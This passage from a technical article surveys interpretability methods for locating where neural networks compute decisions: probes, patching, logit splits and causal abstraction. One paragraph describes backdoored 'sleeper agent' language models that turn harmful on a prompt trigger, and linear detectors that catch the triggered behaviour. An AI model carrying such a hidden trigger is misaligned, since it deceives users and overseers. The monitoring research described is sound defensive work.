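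A classifier can contain an unused copy of its answer in the same way. Suppose one unit in layer 5 holds the class that the network will output, but the later layers don't use this unit and compute the class again from other features. A probe on layer 5 would then match the network's output on all 1,000 images, including the ones it misclassifies, but deleting the unit would not change any of those outputs.

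#### Probes that read different directions from the head

Trained networks can show a similar mismatch even at the layer just before the head. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a four-layer transformer that predicts the next symbol from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible prediction depends on the probabilities of those states given the symbols so far. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these probabilities from the activations at the final normalisation step. They then shifted the activations along the probes' directions and compared the network's new output with the correct prediction for the shifted probabilities.

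They compared an ordinary least-squares probe, a probe with a penalty on large weights, and directions found by searching directly for an effect on the output. All errors in the table are mean squared errors.

| Directions from | Error in reading the probabilities | Error after intervention | Angle to the directions found by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Probe with penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
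| Search by effect on output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

The ordinary probe was the most accurate, but it read directions that hardly affected the output. The formula for its weights explains why. Along each principal direction of the activations, a least-squares probe has the weight

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation and the target, σ² is the variance of the activation along that direction, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. If cov is 0.001 and σ² is 0.0001, the weight without a penalty is 10. With λ/n = 0.1, it drops to about 0.01. A direction with a covariance and variance of 1 would keep a weight of 0.91. Without a penalty, the probe can therefore rely heavily on directions in which the activations barely vary, provided they correlate slightly with the target.

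Overfitting to a small sample cannot explain this result, because the data contained every sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability. Emneby and colleagues found a similar pattern for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, but they trained and scored those probes on the same 8,000 examples with 4,096 features, so the ordinary probe's accuracy is partly due to overfitting. They also chose the penalty that made interventions work best, which partly explains the penalised probe's success but not the ordinary probe's failure.

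#### The best layer for a probe

The layer where a probe does best can also differ from the layer where an intervention has the most effect, as in the transformer that counts objects. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 research-planning conversations, with speakers ranging from a high-school student to a professor. A probe for the partner's level of expertise was most accurate at layer 8, at 0.79 (chance is 0.25), and its accuracy fell to near chance by layer 40. The researchers then took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference in activations to one of them. This moved a readout in the last layer by 1 percent of the distance between the two conversations when done at layer 8, and by 86 percent when done at layer 36.

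Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model represents expertise early and uses it late. The early result is good reason to doubt step 3, but it does not prove that the information at layer 8 goes unused, because the rest of the conversation still reflected the original partner and later layers could use it. The late result partly follows from the method. Adding the full difference gives that position the other conversation's activation, and the closer this happens to the readout, the fewer layers remain to alter it.

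Probe accuracy that stays about the same across layers also doesn't show where the network uses the information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, a probe using a single direction was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, but intervening along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5.

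### A network in which every layer supports the same probes

Step 3 leads to an absurd result in a deep linear network. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by an invertible matrix M, so h_(k+1) = M h_k. A probe with weights uM⁻¹ on h_(k+1) then gives exactly the same scores as a probe with weights u on h_k, and every probe on h_(k+1) likewise has an equivalent on h_k. Every layer therefore supports the same linear classifiers, and the best possible depth profile is flat from the raw input onward.

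The four-step argument would then imply that the decision is complete in the input, before any layer has run. This is true in the sense that a trained network gives the same answer every time it receives the same input. But the input alone does not determine which of many possible distinctions the network's output will reflect.

For example, suppose the first layer computes (x_1 + x_2, x_1 − x_2) and the head answers "A" if the second number is positive. The network then answers "A" whenever x_1 is larger than x_2. Either swapping the two rows of the first layer's matrix or making the head use the first number instead would make the network answer "A" whenever x_1 + x_2 is positive. In each case, linear probes can compute both distinctions from either the input or the hidden layer. The distinction the network reports therefore depends on both the first layer and the head.

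Layers can also change the representations substantially without changing the best linear accuracy. In *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) study trained deep linear networks, assuming nearly orthogonal training examples and weights that are small, balanced between layers and close to low-rank. They prove that the ratio of within-class to between-class spread shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer, while the class means move apart in angle at a linear rate.

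They also trained a network with three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones on CIFAR-10. Probes on the first few layers already classified the training images almost perfectly, but the linear layers continued to compress the classes, much as the later layers of a fully nonlinear network did. These linear layers could not have improved the best linear classifier, but they changed the clusters that the head receives.

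### Three meanings of "source"

Calling the head the source of a decision could mean that it makes the classes separable, that it determines which distinction becomes the output, or that it causes a particular error.

#### What makes the classes separable

A linear head needs the classes to be linearly separable already in the last representation, so in that sense it is not the source of the decision. A successful probe on layer k shows that they are separable by layer k, though only its improvement over probes on the raw input and on an untrained network is due to the trained layers.

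The head indirectly affects what the earlier layers learn during training, because the gradient of the loss reaches them through it. But the experiments with fixed heads showed that the head itself does not need to learn.

#### What selects the output

Suppose a trained network has ten classes and 95 percent accuracy, and we move every row of its head, with its bias, down one place, so that the score for "cat" comes out as the score for "dog" and so on. The network now misclassifies every image it used to classify correctly, so its accuracy is at most 5 percent. But the activations before the head haven't changed, so a probe on any earlier layer would have the same weights and accuracy as before.

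The head's ten rows can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the resulting networks all have the same depth profile up to the head. We therefore cannot tell from the profile whether the head gives the right answers. The same is true of every layer after k, because a probe on layer k depends only on the layers up to k. For example, resetting the late layers of VGG-19 badly damaged its output but could not have affected a probe on any earlier layer.

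A defender of the four-step argument could reply that a reordered head only gives the classes the wrong names, and that the grouping must be determined earlier because the network still groups the same images together. This reply is right about separation, since the classes are just as separable at layer k whichever head follows. The trained network therefore does not need its head to create the separation.

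The reply is wrong about grouping in general, because changing one weight in the XOR network's head produced OR, which groups the inputs differently. How much grouping is left to the head depends on the last representation. If every class has collapsed to a single point, a head can rename or merge classes but can't split one. If the classes are spread out, as they are for test images, the head's weights also determine where the boundaries lie, and so how the network classifies borderline images.

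Selection can also take more than one step. In multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) distinguishes the content of the winning option from the symbol the model has to output, and probes for each before the answer token. A model could select "Paris" before it computes that "Paris" is option B. A probe for the content would then succeed at a layer where the letter is still undetermined.

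#### What causes an error

Average accuracy does not explain individual mistakes. Suppose the network calls a cat a dog. One way to investigate is to train a probe on the network's own answers instead of the true labels, then score it on new images that the network gets wrong. On most training images the two kinds of label coincide, so the probe mainly learns features that go with both. On a mistake they differ, and the probe's answer indicates which one the layer favours:

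- If the probe answers "dog", the layer already contains features that go with the wrong answer.
- If it answers "cat", even though its training rewarded it for imitating the network, the layer still favours the right class. Later layers or the head probably introduced the error.

Applying a probe at every layer can show where its answer changes from "cat" to "dog". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses probes that predict whether an option is correct according to the language model.

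The result needs a baseline, because any classifier whose errors differ from the network's will often be right where the network is wrong. If the probe's errors were independent of the network's, a probe with 90 percent accuracy would classify about 90 of the network's 100 mistakes correctly, even if the layer did not favour the right class in any meaningful sense. A probe on a separately trained network, scored on the same 100 images, would show how many of them another classifier gets right.

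Training a probe on the true labels of the mistakes creates a different problem. With two classes, the true label of a mistake is always the class the network did not choose, so a probe could score 100 percent by detecting the network's answer and reversing it. With more classes, this works only if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as when the network nearly always labels wolves as dogs.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a linear probe of this kind on the last layer, using only cases where a language model had picked the wrong one of about 50 candidates. In one condition the probe found the right candidate 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. Knowing the wrong answer rules out only one of 50 candidates, so the probe could not have scored this well by simply reversing the model's answer. Unless the mistakes were highly regular, the right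 answer was linearly available in the last layer. A different head might still not have done better overall, because a map that works on the mistakes might fail on inputs the model got right. Training a new head on all kinds of inputs, with the other layers frozen, would test this.

Predicting an error is also different from finding its cause. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. This may partly reflect question difficulty, but when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe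 still ranked the right one higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs.

However, steering the model along directions from related probes did not improve its answers, and a second language model that read only the text predicted success about as well as the probe. The probe may just detect signs of a bad start that are visible in the text. Kirin therefore does not claim that the model uses this information.

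To show that one part of a network caused an error, a researcher has to change that part and check whether the error disappears. Several parts may pass this test, in which case there may be no single cause. Kang and colleagues corrected many errors on rare classes by replacing only the head, but fine-tuning all the layers corrected many of them too.

### The strongest conclusion from each kind of evidence

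| Evidence | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| A linear probe on layer k is as accurate as the network on new inputs | The classes are linearly available at layer k, so the network does not need its head to make them separable |
| The probe also gives the network's own answers, including its mistakes, more often than a separate network does | Layer k makes this network's particular answers linearly predictable, whether or not later layers use the same features |
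| A probe trained on the network's answers gives the right class on its mistakes, more often than a probe on a separate network | Layer k still favours the right class for those inputs, and the error probably arises later |
| Patching layer k from another input produces that input's answer | The network uses something at layer k that differs between the two inputs |
| A new head on frozen layers corrects errors on new inputs | The old head's weights were one cause of those errors |

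The evidence in the first row is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off harmful behaviour. A simple linear detector on the models' activations identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. A monitor only has to recognise the behaviour, so it can work well even if the model never uses the direction that the detector reads.

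## How to locate the layer that performs the transformation

The layer that performs the transformation is the one whose computation makes a concept linearly extractable when no linear map could extract it from any position before. A successful probe or patch is not enough to identify this layer, because later layers may only carry the concept forward. To find it, a researcher has to compare each step's input with its output, then test whether the network relies on the difference.

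1. Fix the concept, the token positions and the pairs of inputs to compare. Closely related concepts, such as a sum and its last digit, can become available at different layers. The two inputs in a pair should differ in the concept and in little else, since patching tests all their differences at once.
2. Train probes on the input and output of every sublayer, with the same type of probe, number of features, amount of training data and controls. Otherwise a rise in accuracy may come from the probe.
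3. Calculate how much each sublayer improves the probe's result. A high score after a sublayer means little if it was just as high before.
4. If the improvement comes at an attention sublayer, probe the other positions too, because attention may have copied the concept from one of them.
5. Patch or ablate (blank out) the sublayer's own output. Patching the whole state would also replace everything that earlier layers contributed.
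6. Ablate other candidate sublayers at the same time, because one may take over when another is missing.
7. If several sublayers share the improvement or the effect, report the whole range of layers. Naming only the highest-scoring one would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

### The gain at each step

Let L_k be the cross-entropy of the probe after step k, measured on new examples. The gain at step k is

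g_k = L_(k−1) − L_k

The fall in a linear probe's cross-entropy from one layer to the next estimates how much linear V-information that step adds, because the uncertainty about the label without any input is the same at every layer and cancels. The falls over successive steps add up to the total fall, so each can be stated as a share of that total.

The same subtraction works for error rates. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 experiment, probe error fell by 0.68, from 0.99 on the input to 0.31 after block 16. The largest fall was 0.10, at block 14, or about 15 percent of the total. Blocks 9 and 16 each account for 0.08, or 12 percent. At least five blocks are needed to account for more than half of the total, so no single block performs the classification. The ranking also depends on the measure. As a share of the errors remaining before each block, block 16 removed slightly more (about 21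 percent) than block 14 (about 20 percent).

Accuracy is a poor measure when it is already near 100 percent. Suppose a probe gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every input before a layer and 0.99 after it. Accuracy is 100 percent both times, but cross-entropy falls from 0.152 to 0.014 bits. However, cross-entropy can also fall when a layer only makes the activations larger, because a penalty on large weights then restricts the probe less. Rescaling every layer's activations to the same average size before training the probes removes this effect.

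A gain across a ResNet-50 block could also come from any of several layers, since each block contains three convolutions. Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step in their small MNIST network. After training, the probe error fell at every step except the linear part of the first fully connected layer, where it rose slightly. Since convolutions are linear maps, a researcher can attribute the gains across them to how the probes were fitted, and look for the transformation at the nonlinear steps.

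### Computing and copying

In a transformer, a concept can appear at a position because a sublayer computed it there or because attention copied it from another position. Suppose positions 1 and 2 hold the bits x_1 and x_2, and the network outputs their XOR at position 3.

| After | What the sublayer did | Probe for XOR at position 2 | Probe for XOR at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | Copied x_1 to position 2 | Chance | Chance |
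| MLP 1 | Computed XOR at position 2 | 100% | Chance |
| Attention 2 | Copied XOR to position 3 | 100% | 100% |

A probe on position 2 shows that the answer was already available there before the second attention sublayer. Someone who probed only position 3 would find one large gain, at that sublayer, and wrongly conclude that it performed the computation.

An MLP processes each position separately, so a genuine gain in probe accuracy across it must come from computation at that position. Attention can also copy information between positions, so a gain across it is ambiguous. If a probe at another position does equally well just before the attention sublayer, copying is enough to explain the gain. If no probe at a single position does as well, attention may have computed the concept by combining several positions.

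Restricting where a network can compute also helps locate the transformation. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied mental arithmetic, where a language model has to answer without writing out any steps. They suppressed input-specific computation at all positions in the first layers, let information reach the last token only in a few middle layers, and forced all remaining computation to happen at the last token. The restricted models kept high accuracy on a wide range of tasks. Late computation at the last token is therefore sufficient for these tasks, although an unrestricted model might also compute part of the answer elsewhere.

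### Patching a layer's state and patching its output

Patching the whole state of a layer reveals almost nothing about where a computation takes place. Let H_k be the activations at all positions after layer k, and let G_k be the rest of the network, so the output is G_k(H_k). If we replace H_k with H_k^source, the state from another run, the output becomes G_k(H_k^source), which is exactly the other run's output. The patch therefore succeeds completely at every layer, whatever the layers do.

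Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, found this in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a value for a row of a table from other rows with known values. Their version has 18 layers and predicts numbers rather than classes. They altered one input column and measured how much of the original prediction ŷ each patch restored:

restoration = (ŷ_patched − ŷ_altered) / (ŷ_original − ŷ_altered)

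Patching the whole state restored about 100 percent at every layer. Gupta and colleagues consider this consistent with a highly distributed representation, but a network that did all its computation in one layer would give the same result.

Patching a single position is more informative, but it still shows where a signal can be intercepted rather than where it is computed. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 adds a class signal to the last position and layer 30 uses it. Patching the last position's state after any layer from 5 to 29 changes the answer, because the signal stays in the residual stream. Patching a single MLP's output instead changes the answer only at layer 5.

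Gupta and colleagues similarly patched the attention output for one group of features at a time. When they altered b in the formula y = a·b + c, patching the block for b in layers 0 to 4 restored more than 100 percent, meaning the prediction overshot the original. Patching the block for a restored about 55 percent, and patching the block for c restored almost nothing. Patching the label block, from which the model reads its prediction, restored close to nothing in the early layers but about 100 percent by layer 17. The signal therefore passes from the input blocks to the label position.

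It is less certain which column each block represents. According to the study, the software expands the three columns to seven features and then combines every three neighbouring features into one block. So a block may contain several columns, or several versions of them.

The layer that stood out also depended on the test. Ablating one attention head had the largest effect at layer 0, while patching the same head restored the most at layer 6. A head can be hard to replace in one layer and carry more of the altered signal in another, so a claim that a particular layer performs the transformation should state which test was used.

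Patches can also change an answer by breaking the model. In a task with two possible answers, A and B, *Test, then Route* (2026) therefore counts an answer as changed only if the model still gives A and B a combined probability of at least 0.30 after the patch. The study also reports the share of the logit difference that each patch transfers, since a patch may have an effect too small to change the answer.

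### Splitting a logit into layer contributions

In a transformer, the additive residual stream allows a more direct calculation. If layer l adds Δ_l to the stream, the final stream is h_L = h_0 + Δ_1 + … + Δ_L. The head is linear, so for any weight vector w:

w·h_L = w·h_0 + Σ_{l=1}^{L} w·Δ_l

Each term w·Δ_l is layer l's direct contribution to the logit. It makes sense to use the difference between two classes' weight vectors, w = w_c − w_d, because a contribution that raises every logit equally has no effect on the answer. Suppose w = (1, −1) for "cat" against "dog":

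| Source | What it adds to the stream | Contribution to cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Layer 2 | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Total | (4, 2) | 2 |

The same calculation works for parts of a layer. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats each attention head and each MLP neuron as a unit that adds a vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can divide the layer's contribution among these units.

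But a layer's direct contribution excludes its effect through later layers. Suppose layer 2 adds (3, 1) only if layer 1's output is in the stream, and otherwise adds nothing. Ablating layer 1 then lowers the total from 2 to −1, a loss of 3, although its direct contribution was only 1. If layer 1 wrote its result in a direction to which the head gives no weight, its direct contribution would be 0 even if layer 2 could do nothing without it. Logit contributions therefore identify the layers that write the answer in the directions the head uses, and these layers may come well after the transformation.

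A negative contribution also doesn't prove that a layer promotes another answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that late MLPs in language models tend to lower the score of the most likely token, apparently offsetting what other layers add.

Normalisation is a further complication. Before the head, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size, s, which depends on all the layers. Holding s at its value from the normal run makes the contributions add up correctly for that run, but they do not predict exactly what happens after an ablation, because the ablation also changes s. If ablating a layer shrinks the stream from length 10 to length 8, for example, every remaining contribution becomes 25 percent larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested this by ablating attention heads and freezing everything after them except the normalisation factor. The change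 in that factor alone restored a significant part of the logit difference.

The split does not carry over exactly to ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU after each addition. For that network, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses integrated gradients, which add up a unit's effect on the output in small steps from a baseline to the real input. In every layer they analysed, the units' contributions add up to the output score, so the totals cannot show which layer matters most. The individual contributions can still show which units within a layer drive a given class. After Melander and colleagues grouped the contributions into recurring patterns, ablating 2 percent of the channels they had selected for "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

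### Testing a proposed intermediate variable

If the sublayer with the largest gain seems to compute an intermediate quantity, a researcher can test whether the network uses that quantity as a proposed algorithm would. The researcher maps each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, then makes corresponding changes in both. If the two respond in the same way, the algorithm describes the network under that mapping. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind such tests.

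Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) applied the test in *PLOT* to a small recurrent network they had trained to add two four-bit binary numbers without errors. The network reads one pair of bits at a time, from right to left, and updates a state of 16 numbers. The school method for addition produces a carry after each pair, so the proposed variables are the carries.

In the base problem, 0001 + 0001, the first carry is 1 and the answer is 0010. In the source problem, 0000 + 0001, the first carry is 0 and the answer is 0001. If we replace only the first carry in the base problem with the one from the source, the algorithm gives 0000, because the rightmost column still gives 0 and the next column no longer receives a 1. The researcher then takes the part of the network's state that supposedly holds the carry and copies its value from the source run into the base run. If the network also outputs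 0000, this is good evidence that the part works as the carry, since 0000 is not the correct answer to either problem.

The share of such pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. The relevant part of the state may not consist of individual units, so distributed alignment search learns a set of directions for the swap:

h′ = h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base)

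The columns of R are perpendicular and have length 1. Training adjusts R to make the network's answers match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the adder, this training reached an average IIA of 0.991. In the run that Chang and colleagues illustrate, the search placed the first three carries in the states directly after the first, second and third pairs of bits, where the school method would produce them.

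Average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can make a patch that does nothing look partly successful. If half the pairs have the same carry in both problems, an unchanged network gives the expected answer on all of them. Chang and colleagues therefore gave equal weight to pairs where the variable changes and pairs where it stays the same. A useful patch has to change the answers in the first group and preserve them in the second.

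High IIA also depends on how flexible the mapping is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that nonlinear mappings reached over 80 percent IIA in networks with random, untrained weights. Evidently, a sufficiently powerful mapping can carry out the algorithm on its own. The paper finds that linear mappings avoid this problem, but like linear probes, they can miss nonlinear codes. An untrained network is a useful control, since the search should fail on it. Even then, as Chang and colleagues point out, high IIA supports the mapping only on the tested pairs and does not prove that it is exact.

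### Addition in a language model

Studies of arithmetic show how much the causal tests can add to a depth profile. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) probed the 32-layer model Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 123+456 = ".

| What Yan measured | When it became available |
|---|---|
| The sum, within a range of ten such as 500–509 | Rose from layer 8, sharply around 16; near 100% from 19 |
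| Whether a column produces a carry | Rose from about layer 14; near 100% by 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | High and stable only after about layer 28 |
| The sum as the logit lens's top token | First at layers 23 to 31, most often at 30 |

Yan interprets this as an orderly process in which the model computes carries and sums, then represents the digits, and finally prepares the output. But it is doubtful that the digits appear so late. Sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so a probe that distinguishes them is already decoding that digit, and it does so almost perfectly at layer 19. The sum probes had about 3,200 training examples per range, while the digit probes had about 800 spread over all three-digit sums. With thousands of features, the smaller and more varied dataset could easily make the digit probes succeed only at a later layer.

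The gap between layer 19 and the logit lens is easier to accept, since the lens measures only the directions that the output head uses. But Yan used no interventions and acknowledges that the results are correlational, so they cannot show which layer computes the sum.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar computation to a single MLP in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and applied distributed alignment search at the last token, after every attention and MLP sublayer. The number of months to add reached the last token at layer 15. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the directions for the starting month changed the answer as predicted almost 100 percent of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, while the rate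 for swapping the result had risen to about 100 percent. The inputs stopped being separately replaceable at the step where the result appeared, which is much better evidence of computation than a rising probe score alone.

Ablations of the MLP's own output support this. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 of its neurons, about 0.2 percent, whose output lay mostly in the directions for the result of addition. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition problems from 95 to 24 percent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86 percent.

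The study also shows why the concept needs a precise definition. The swaps at layer 18 succeeded with "the resulting month" as the variable, but the MLP had computed a sum, which later layers turned into a month. Swaps between month questions alone could not reveal this, because the sum determines the month. Feucht and colleagues therefore patched the result from "six months after August", where the answer is February, into an ordinary addition problem. The model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8, and the patch never raised the probability of a month. Results of 3 and 15, which both mean March, also led to different numbers. Probes for the circular arrangement of months did not reliably find the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

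Patching also helps locate errors. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, patching its result into an addition problem still produced the correct sum in 63 percent of cases. In those cases, the mistake probably arose after layer 18, in the conversion from number to month.

### Choosing an option and then its letter

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* studies how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained linear probes on school science questions to identify the winning option from the tokens after the list of options. In ordinary questions the second option is always B, so a successful probe could be reading either the option's place in the list or its letter. The researchers therefore shuffled the letters, kept the option texts in the same order, and tested the same probes without retraining.

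| Where the probe sits | Accuracy for the option's place | Accuracy for its new letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option, middle layers | High | Collapses |
| Directly before the answer, late layers | Collapses | Close to the ceiling |

The choice of content therefore becomes available before the letter does, and at a different token position. Someone who probed only the last token for the letter would see accuracy rise late and might wrongly conclude that the model had not chosen until then.

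Patching the directions of these probes had almost no effect after the last option but a strong effect at the opening bracket directly before the answer. Positions before the bracket can still matter. In another experiment, the researchers patched a single direction that distinguishes correct from incorrect options, at the line break after each option. They copied the value from each option in the original question to the option with the same letter in a version with the letters swapped. This restored 87 percent of the original letter's lost logit in Llama and 45 percent in Qwen. Copying the value to the option with the same text restored almost nothing in either model.

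The researchers suggest that the direction is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the direction marks an option as correct. The option with the right text was already correct in the altered question, so copying the mark there changed nothing. Copying it to the option with the original letter marked a different option as correct, and the model's answer shifted towards that option's letter.

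Chang and colleagues found the same order with causal abstraction in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers. Swapping the place of the correct option at the last token worked best at layer 17 (IIA 0.922). For the letter, the best layer was 20 in a full search (IIA 0.870) and 23 or 24 with other methods, one of which reached an IIA of 0.958. These swaps changed the residual stream rather than a sublayer's output, so they show where the letter can be intercepted. The best summary is layer 17 for the place and layers 20 to 24 for the letter.

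### When no single layer is responsible

The search should not always end in one layer. Gupta and colleagues also gave TabPFN a task with 50 columns, in which the target is the square of their sum. Patching any single block restored almost nothing at any of the 18 layers, because the answer depends on all the columns together. A network may therefore still perform a computation even when no individual patch restores it.

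Another obstacle is that other layers can compensate for an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* found this after ablating one attention layer of a language model. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units and so might be expected to encourage compensation. Freezing the later layers at their normal outputs during the ablation prevents them from compensating, so comparing the results with and without freezing shows how large the effect was.

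Recalling facts seems to involve both distributed computation and backups. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested two models on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the representation of the name after some layer and fed it unchanged to all later layers. On average, the model could still answer correctly when they froze it after layer 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B.

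They then looked for a small set of layers that was enough to reach that point. They passed the representation of Merkel's name only through the chosen layers and gave the layers in between activations for another person, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process the name.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the path, including the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
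| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Neither model has one layer that retrieves the fact, and for most prompts a second set of layers can also retrieve it. Hochman and colleagues also tested whether each layer on a path transformed the name's representation or passed information to later positions. They gave the layer the wrong person's activations but restored its correct output at the name. If the answer stayed correct, the layer's only necessary role was to transform the representation. In about half of Llama's main paths, at least one layer also had to pass information on, so a layer can do both.

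The alternative paths appeared only under intervention, and Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use them in normal runs. Their depth also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the most recent representation of the correct name instead of another person's, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average rather than 13.9. Their average length barely changed, from 9.5 to 9.0. The number of layers the computation needs is therefore a more stable finding than their location.
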